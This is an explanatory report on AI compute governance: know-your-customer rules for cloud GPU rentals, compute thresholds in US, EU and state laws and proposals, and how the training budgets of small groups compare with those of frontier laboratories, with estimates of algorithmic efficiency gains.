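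Under the rule, a researcher in Shanghai who wants to rent an exported H200 from a local cloud company could in principle be listed in an American licence application. The rule does not affect someone who rents the same type of chip in Texas. BIS expected only about 100 additional applications a year, but each could cover thousands of chips.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. It would authorise BIS to regulate remote use of controlled chips as it regulates exports, with licences and penalties. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects that this could disrupt compliance work at cloud companies, which have relied for nearly twenty years on the understanding that remote use is not regulated like an export. The bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, and does not appear to have become law.

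A narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed on 26 June. Introduced by Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would help providers that already want to report a suspicious customer, but it would do little about those that never ask who their customers are.

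### The EU, the UK and China

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the developers of models, not on the companies that rent GPUs to them. Cloud companies must comply with EU sanctions, like any business, but no general EU law requires them to verify the identity of a customer who wants to train a model.

The UK has no such law either, and no compute threshold for AI models. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, is meant to protect data centres and IT services from attack and doesn't cover their customers' identities.

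China has the most widespread identity checks. Its Cybersecurity Law requires companies that provide internet access and various other online services to obtain their users' real identities, and Chinese cloud companies verify people who rent servers. These checks predate the concern about large AI models and apply regardless of what the customer uses the server for.

### What falls outside the rules

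Even if BIS had finished the 2024 rule, providers would not have had to verify the information they collected from American customers, because the underlying order concerns foreign attackers. A rule aimed at dangerous uses of AI in general would need a different legal basis, since Americans can misuse a model as easily as foreigners can.

The rule would have applied to US companies but not to their foreign subsidiaries. Industry had argued that including the subsidiaries would exceed the president's order, and BIS agreed. The rule would have covered foreign providers with no American parent only if they resold American capacity.

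Marketplaces also complicate identity checks because each rental involves three parties: the site takes the payment, a host supplies the machine, and the customer runs the software. The rule defines a provider as "any United States Person that offers any Infrastructure as a Service product", which could arguably cover both the site and an American who rents out a spare gaming computer. Making each host check passports would be impractical and bad for privacy, so the site is the natural place for a check. The proposal let resellers adopt their supplier's identification programme, and a similar arrangement might work for hosts.

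Most legal thresholds apply only to very large training runs, which leaves out small accounts, but the 2024 proposal had no lower limit.

Identity checks on cloud customers don't apply to people who use their own hardware. Export controls cover shipments abroad, but a person who buys a graphics card in a shop at home doesn't normally have to show identification. Groups can also train a model on pooled hardware without a cloud company overseeing the whole run.

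### Compute thresholds in law and proposals

Several laws use training computation to decide which AI models to regulate. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that can generate text or images normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its developer must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties, with some exemptions for open models. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also notify the Commission, test the model for serious dangers and report incidents.

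California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both start at 10²⁶ FLOP, and their heaviest duties apply only to large companies. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have required operators of large enough computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computation to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

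The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that the world should stop developing more powerful AI for now, has proposed much lower limits. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require supervision of training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴.

The table prices each threshold on H100s at the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation.

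| Rule or proposal | FLOP | Rental cost | Who is bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty, supervision | 10²² | $19,000 | governments, and through them developers and data centres | proposal |
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ | $190,000 | developer | in force |
| Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | $190,000 | developer | revoked January 2025 |
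| MIRI's treaty, ban | 10²⁴ | $1.9 million | governments, and through them developers and data centres | proposal |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $19 million | developer | in force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $190 million | developer | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $190 million | developer | takes effect January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110, other models | 10²⁶ | $190 million | developer, and provider for foreign customers | revoked January 2025 |
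| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | $190 million | developer and provider | vetoed September 2024 |

No threshold now in force applies to companies because they rent out GPUs.

The laws are written in terms of operations, so the dollar figures change with rental prices. Since the start of 2024, the cost of 10²³ FLOP has ranged from about $120,000 at the lowest H100 price to about $410,000 at the highest.

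A group with $1 million can buy five times the computing power of the EU's lower threshold. Covenant-72B, the largest of the pooled runs, is also well above that threshold. A group with $10 million can reach about half of the EU's upper threshold and a twentieth of the American ones.

Fine-tuning rarely makes a small group responsible as a developer under the EU rules. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, a third is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $3.7 million.

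MIRI's treaty is the only entry that would cover hobbyists and university laboratories. Puro-2B, whose final run cost its developers $6,900, took 1.7 × 10²² FLOP and would have needed supervision. The draft would also require monitoring of clusters with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. In BF16 speed, that is about 76 RTX 5090s, fewer than the 96 used to finish Puro-2B. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP but about five years to reach the proposed ban at 10²⁴, which helps explain why the draft allows clusters of that size without monitoring.

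### The case for checks by compute providers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known case for these checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Under their proposal, providers would have to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Banks have long had a similar duty to know their customers.

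They argue that a government can control rented computing power more precisely than it can control chips that are sold. An exporter can't take back a chip after shipping it, but a provider can limit how much computation a customer gets and cut off access at any time. Checks on rental would also address a weakness in export controls, since a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one. The reports would also give officials early warning of an unexpectedly large training run.

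Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which describes four roles for providers: protecting models and data centres from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers claim about their work, and enforcing the rules. They also argue that providers can often tell large training runs from inference, and estimate their size, without reading the customer's code or data.

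The estimate of size is simple arithmetic. A provider knows how many GPU-hours it has sold, and an H100 can't exceed its peak speed. Sixty-four H100s running for 30 days provide 46,080 GPU-hours, so the customer can have performed at most

46,080 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

in BF16. At 40% utilisation, the true figure is about 6.6 × 10²². The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with certainty, but it would need more information to tell whether the customer passed the EU's threshold of 10²³. Work in FP8 would double the maximum.

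The case for identity checks is strongest for very large customers, because there are few of them, they negotiate contracts anyway, and a check would cost a tiny fraction of a $190 million bill. The case is much weaker for people with small budgets, whom a scheme aimed at frontier models would deliberately exempt.

### Objections and replies

Privacy was a main concern of the internet industry. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association, wrote that it had "grave concerns" about the 2024 proposal's effects on companies and on users who value the privacy of personal and commercial information. Providers would have to collect information about every customer to identify the foreign ones, and a database of names, payment details and internet addresses would attract thieves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal already gave some protection by omitting national identification numbers and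 restricting the records to people who need them. The Bureau had also asked whether providers should delete information about customers who turn out to be American. Heim and colleagues' approach would reduce a different risk, that providers might inspect what customers do, but providers would still have to store identities.

BIS estimated the cost of the identity checks at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure is based on about 25 affected companies, many of which already collect similar information. The high figure includes about 1,800 telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't resell cloud computing, so the true cost is likely to be well below the maximum.

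The burden per customer matters more to small users. BIS expected identification, verification and record-keeping to take a provider an average of 20 minutes per customer. At $102.30 an hour, the rate BIS used for its own staff, that is $34, or as much as 12 hours of H100 rental. This cost is negligible on a $100,000 order but could make a trial rental of a few dollars unprofitable. Requiring checks only above a spending threshold would solve this problem, although BIS rejected a related idea, exempting small providers, because attackers could then use those providers.

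Some critics doubt that the checks would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, supports the aim of stopping foreign attackers but argues that flaws in the proposals would make them ineffective. Others told BIS that skilled attackers know how to avoid identity checks. That is probably true of intelligence services and experienced criminals, but checks can still deter less capable people and leave evidence for investigators. BIS acknowledged that it lacked the data to value these benefits, so nobody knows whether they would exceed the costs.

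Foreign competition affects the AI reports more than the identity checks. If only American companies had to report training runs, foreign customers could switch to providers in other countries, and the United States would lose both the revenue and the information. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, therefore recommend delaying the AI monitoring until allies adopt matching rules. They call the identity requirement an important step despite its limitations. Egan and Heim also consider international agreement necessary in the long run.

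Customers might also split a large order among several accounts or companies, so that no provider sees the total. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and deliberately dividing a sum to avoid the report is an offence. A compute rule could copy both provisions, and a government office that receives reports from all providers could add up what each verified customer has rented. This would catch split orders only if providers reported amounts well below the final threshold, which would cover more ordinary customers. Splitting one training run between distant sites also slows it down, but the pooled runs show that the slowdown is tolerable at moderate scale.

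Fixed thresholds become less useful as developers learn to do more with less computation. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5, two of the strongest open-weight models of their time, both stayed below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Egan and Heim propose making the threshold adjustable, and the AI Act lets the Commission change its thresholds and designate individual models that fall below them. But if a threshold is lowered to keep up with progress, it will eventually cover small companies and university groups. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would apply to anyone who spent $1.9 million on one training run.

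Training thresholds also miss people who misuse finished models. In the October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, attacks on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 each, and that much computing would not stand out among a provider's ordinary customers. The 2024 proposal would at least have given investigators a name to start from, though providers would have verified it only for foreign customers. But providers would also have had to collect information about the many customers who have done nothing wrong.

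## The gap between small budgets and frontier laboratories

With $10 million, a group can pay for more computation than DeepSeek used to train V3, one of the strongest models at the end of 2024. Frontier laboratories work on a much larger scale. A $10 million budget falls short of the largest known training run by a factor of about 100, of a year of OpenAI's research computing by about 2,000, and of OpenAI's planned spending on computation in 2026 by 5,000.

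### The largest training run

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 200,000 H100s 73 days and cost about $960 million at the October 2026 H100 price. A budget of $1 million therefore buys about a thousandth of the run, and $10 million buys about a hundredth.

Grok 4's figure was the largest anyone had published by September 2025, and there may be no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Laboratories rarely disclose how many parameters or tokens they used, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments about cost to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

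The newest model doesn't always have the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI probably chose a smaller final run for GPT-5 because a larger one would have delayed the release. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year, so its final runs alone would have wrongly suggested that it was scaling down.

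### Research computing

Most of a laboratory's research computing goes into experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
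|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The last column is uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each final run from its FLOP. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without that model's family, the share drops to about 12%.

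Small projects seem to spend a larger share on the final run. The share was 34% for the Tamil model Agaram and 37%, measured by energy, for BLOOM. This may be because followers can skip experiments that others have already done. Denain and Wu found only weak support for this pattern among the three companies. MiniMax fits it, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

OpenAI also provides the best evidence of how many chips research computing uses, because it has disclosed its computers' power use. They used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips using NVIDIA's sales of each model. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending is 1.64 million.

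About half of that capacity, or 900,000 H100-equivalents, went to research. In four hours, a fleet of that size provides as many GPU-hours as $10 million buys at the October 2026 price. At 40% utilisation, it could repeat the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about 16 hours. Experiments usually run at lower utilisation, so they get less useful work from the same number of chips.

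OpenAI probably had the most computing power, but not by much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic at 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory at about a million and xAI at about 600,000. These figures include the chips used to serve customers.

### Yearly spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $10 million in less than two hours. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, and planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

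Large buyers have usually paid less for the same computation. Epoch AI cites a survey from August 2025 that put three-year H100 contracts at $1.30 an hour, roughly half the on-demand price. Google, which designs its own chips, may pay less than $1 for the equivalent of an H100-hour.

Large buyers' price advantage was less clear in 2026. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs, presumably of the Blackwell generation. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, or $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, while small customers were renting actual H100s for $2.74 an hour. Google gets newer chips with more memory and faster links, so the prices aren't directly comparable. But a small customer whose job runs well on H100s could pay less for the same amount of arithmetic than Google does under this deal.

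The table applies all three measures to the four budgets.

| Budget | Share of Grok 4's training run | Time OpenAI's research fleet needs for the same GPU-hours | Share of OpenAI's planned 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1/190,000 | 7 seconds | 1/10,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 1/9,600 | 2.4 minutes | 1/500,000 |
| $1 million | 1/960 | 24 minutes | 1/50,000 |
| $10 million | 1/96 | 4 hours | 1/5,000 |

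### How fast the gap grows

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. The performance per dollar of new AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Even if small buyers had received all of that improvement, a fixed budget would have fallen behind by a factor of about 3.4 (5 ÷ 1.49) each year, or nearly 40 over three years.

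Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Google's and Amazon's own chips offer the best value in the data, but Epoch AI prices them at what those companies pay their manufacturers. Small customers can rent these chips at a price that includes Google's or Amazon's margin.

Small customers received very little of the improvement. An on-demand H100 cost about $3.00 an hour in late 2024, and the transaction price was $2.74 in October 2026. At a trend of 49% a year, the price of the same computation would have fallen by more than half over those two years. The price of the RTX 5090 nearly tripled between September 2025 and December 2026. A person with a fixed budget therefore fell behind the frontier almost as fast as it advanced.

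Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) calculated in January 2025 that the largest training run to date would take a single RTX 3090 gaming card about 45,000 years at full speed. By July, Grok 4's run would have taken an RTX 5090 about 76,000 years, even though the newer card is about six times as fast on these figures.

It is not known whether the computation used in frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year through 2026. If it did, the largest run of December 2026 took about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and $10 million buys a thousandth of that. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

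Small buyers could find it harder to get chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the top laboratories may take a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years. That would leave less for everyone else unless chip production speeds up.

### The access effect and the performance effect

The distance to the current frontier is a different matter from the cost of matching a model that already exists. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe both with a simple model:

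computation = f(dollars)

performance = g(computation) = g(f(dollars))

Better chips improve f, so a dollar buys more operations. Better training methods improve g, so the same operations produce a better model. Each year, these improvements together lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and raise the performance that a given sum of money buys (the performance effect).

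The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. This drop in the cost of reaching the same accuracy is the access effect. Someone who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a better classifier than in 2017, which is the performance effect.

The performance effect also helps rich buyers. If better methods make every FLOP three times as productive, a student with one rented GPU and a laboratory with a million chips both gain a factor of three, so the ratio between them stays the same. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually reach a new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually by individuals. By the time individuals reach it, the leaders will have newer capabilities.

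This picture depends on three assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax. The first is that everyone's spending stays constant, but the leaders have raised theirs much faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. The second is that everyone has the same methods, but OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's design and training, after describing GPT-2's in detail in 2019.

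Individuals and small groups can use models they did not train. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the best of these trail the best closed models by months. For most purposes, access to such a model matters far more than the cost of training an equivalent one.

A lead can also stop mattering. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a laboratory with a thousand times more computation has no useful advantage at that task. But where people compete directly, as in financial trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot. Misuse often requires only a model good enough to cause harm, so an older one may do if defences haven't improved.

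### The cost of matching a past model

The access effect can be put into a formula:

cost now = C ÷ (aᵗ × k)

C is the number of FLOP the original model took, t is the number of years since then, and k is the number of FLOP a dollar buys now. The efficiency gain, a, is the factor by which the computation needed for the same performance falls each year.

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and came out in March 2023, 3.7 years before late November 2026. At the October H100 price, k is 5.2 × 10¹⁷. If a is 3, the cost of matching GPT-4 is

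2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3³·⁷ × 5.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ $660,000

If a is 6, it is about $50,000. With no efficiency gain at all, it would be $38 million.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of years before a budget B is enough, if chip prices stay the same:

t = ln(C ÷ (k × B)) ÷ ln a

With a $1 million budget and a threefold annual gain, the wait after release is 3.3 years for GPT-4, ending in mid-2026, and 6.3 years for Grok 4, ending in late 2031. With a sixfold annual gain, the waits are 2.0 and 3.8 years. Grok 4's wait is longer because its training used about 25 times as many FLOP as GPT-4's.

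### Rival estimates of the efficiency gain

The whole calculation depends on *a*, which researchers know only roughly. The standard figure of about 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied the pretraining of language models from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also arrived at 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests into one scale, has a main estimate of 6. Its estimates within two families of Meta's Llama models are 5 and 4.

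MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range of 16 to 60 times per year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line through the models that needed the least computation for their ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the whole literature and gives its author's personal guess of 10 times per year. The same author helped write the study with the standard figure.

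| Estimate | Yearly gain | Uncertainty | Cost of matching GPT-4, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | $660,000 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 | 2 to 40 | $660,000 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2 to 50 | $50,000 |
| Epoch AI's author | 10 | 2 to 50 | $7,700 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 | | $1,300 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 | | $10 |

The last row can't be right as a forecast, because ten dollars buys less than four hours on one H100, and nobody can train anything close to GPT-4 from scratch in that time. A rate measured among the most efficient models over two years evidently doesn't apply to every model and budget.

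Part of the problem is that few models have known training computation. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. Extrapolating from those two models gives a yearly efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, as Epoch AI points out. The statistical studies avoid such absurd results by assuming that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the standard figure far too high or too low.

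Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, also inflates the estimates. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training computation, but that figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation still saves a small group money because someone else has already paid to train the teacher, but it cannot produce a capability that no teacher has.

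### Smaller gains at smaller scale

A new method may save more computation in a large run than in a small one. To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most changes saved less than half the computation. All the changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains, because some of the improvements overlap.

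Switching from LSTMs, an older design, to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, saved more computation at higher accuracy. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM for a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less for a higher level. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all improvements between 2012 and 2023. At the smallest scale, the total was about 76-fold, even after adding estimates from other studies for better data and tokenizers. This works out to about 1.5-fold a year over 11 years, similar to the improvement in chips.

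Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. This disadvantages small budgets less than it first appears, because "small" in these experiments means roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and $5,000 buys more than a thousand times the upper figure. The estimate of 3,360-fold applies to a run that would cost about $25,000 at October 2026 prices, within the $100,000 tier. A group with that much money would already get most of the benefit, provided the curves continue as assumed. That is far from certain, because the researchers extended them across about five orders of magnitude.

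The study also provides little evidence about progress since GPT-4. Most of the estimated gain comes from two changes, the Transformer in 2017 and a better balance between parameters and training text in 2022, and anyone training a model today starts with both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers newer models, but its data were too sparse to test whether gains differ between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the range that matters most here.

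Better training text may be the larger source of recent gains, and it seems to help small runs too. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of data sets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Its developers claim that their best data set makes training ten times as efficient, though most older collections of web text are within a factor of three of each other.

### Checking the formula against real runs

Real training runs give a better idea of what a small group can expect. Each row below compares an older model with a later one that scored about the same or better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and shows the yearly gain calculated from the difference in computation.

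| Older model | Later model | FLOP, older | FLOP, later | Years between | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Puro-2B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²² | 6.2 | at least 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Covenant-72B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | gpt-oss-20b | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 3 × 10²³ | 2.4 | 5.7 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 had similar MMLU scores (87.1% and 86.4%), so a gain of about threefold a year fits this pair well. Puro-2B scored 13 points higher than GPT-3, so its figure is a minimum. Covenant-72B did much worse than the formula predicts, partly because its developers had to train it over the internet.

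OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, comes closest to showing that someone could match GPT-4 for $660,000. It scored about 85% on MMLU, and Epoch AI reports that it used about as much training computation as GPT-3, an amount that would cost around $600,000 at the October 2026 price. But OpenAI had larger models that could help produce its training data, and gpt-oss-20b writes out long reasoning before it answers, so it uses more computation per question. MMLU is also a narrow test, since a small model can match GPT-4 on exam questions and still know fewer obscure facts.

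At the smallest scale, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and Karpathy's nanochat matched its score for $73 in January 2026. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, partly because hardware became cheaper. If the price of computation fell by 30–50% a year over that period, the methods improved by somewhat less than 2-fold a year.

 

These comparisons suggest that a small group training from scratch shouldn't count on a gain of more than about threefold a year. The formula also covers only one successful run at 40% utilisation. At 20%, which is more typical of small teams, the estimate rises from $660,000 to $1.3 million. If the final run takes a third of the project's computation, as it did for Agaram and BLOOM, the total is about $4 million. SmolLM3, whose training run would cost about $630,000 to repeat, is a capable small model but well below GPT-4.

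### Could a dangerous system need far less computation?

Some researchers worry that today's frontier training runs are a poor guide to how much computation a dangerous system needs, and their main example is the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating the brain's computation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a plausible range.

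An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and rents for $2.74 an hour. Thirty years of work at that speed comes to

10¹⁵ × 30 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP

which costs about $1.8 million to rent at 40% utilisation. That is about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's run. With Carlsmith's range, the cost runs from $18,000 to $180 million. If a person can learn everything an adult knows with that much computation, an AI system might in principle do the same.

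The brain shows that such efficiency is possible, but not how to achieve it. Carlsmith's estimate is for running a brain, and he warns that the right software may be very hard to create. Evolution also shaped the newborn brain's structure over hundreds of millions of years, which a count of one lifetime's computation leaves out. Memory could also be an obstacle. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,250 H100s.

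Specialised models are a more immediate concern. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That much computation costs about $190 at the October 2026 price. AlphaFold shows that a model can be the best in the world at a scientific task with little computing power, although it is not a weapon and building it took scarce expertise and data. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

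The main reply to the argument from undiscovered algorithms is that finding them takes a lot of computing power. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Ideas that fail in small models can also work in large ones. Teaching GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, yet this training became very important for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage was modest at small scale, so a researcher with a small budget might have overlooked it.

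Small experiments have produced many useful ideas. The Muon optimiser came from a contest in which each attempt costs a few dollars. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. These are mostly improvements to an existing design, though, and none cut the cost of training a thousandfold by itself.

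A small group is therefore more likely to repeat a laboratory's discovery than to make a comparable one first. Expensive experiments slow down the first developer, but they don't stop others from copying the method once it is public. Denain and Wu similarly argue that a company that learns what worked for a competitor could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

Pilz and colleagues see the time between a laboratory's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread as time to prepare defences. The cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to $1 million in a little over six years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or in three years if it improved tenfold a year. If the laboratory publishes the model's parameters, or someone steals them, others can get the capability without waiting for training costs to fall.
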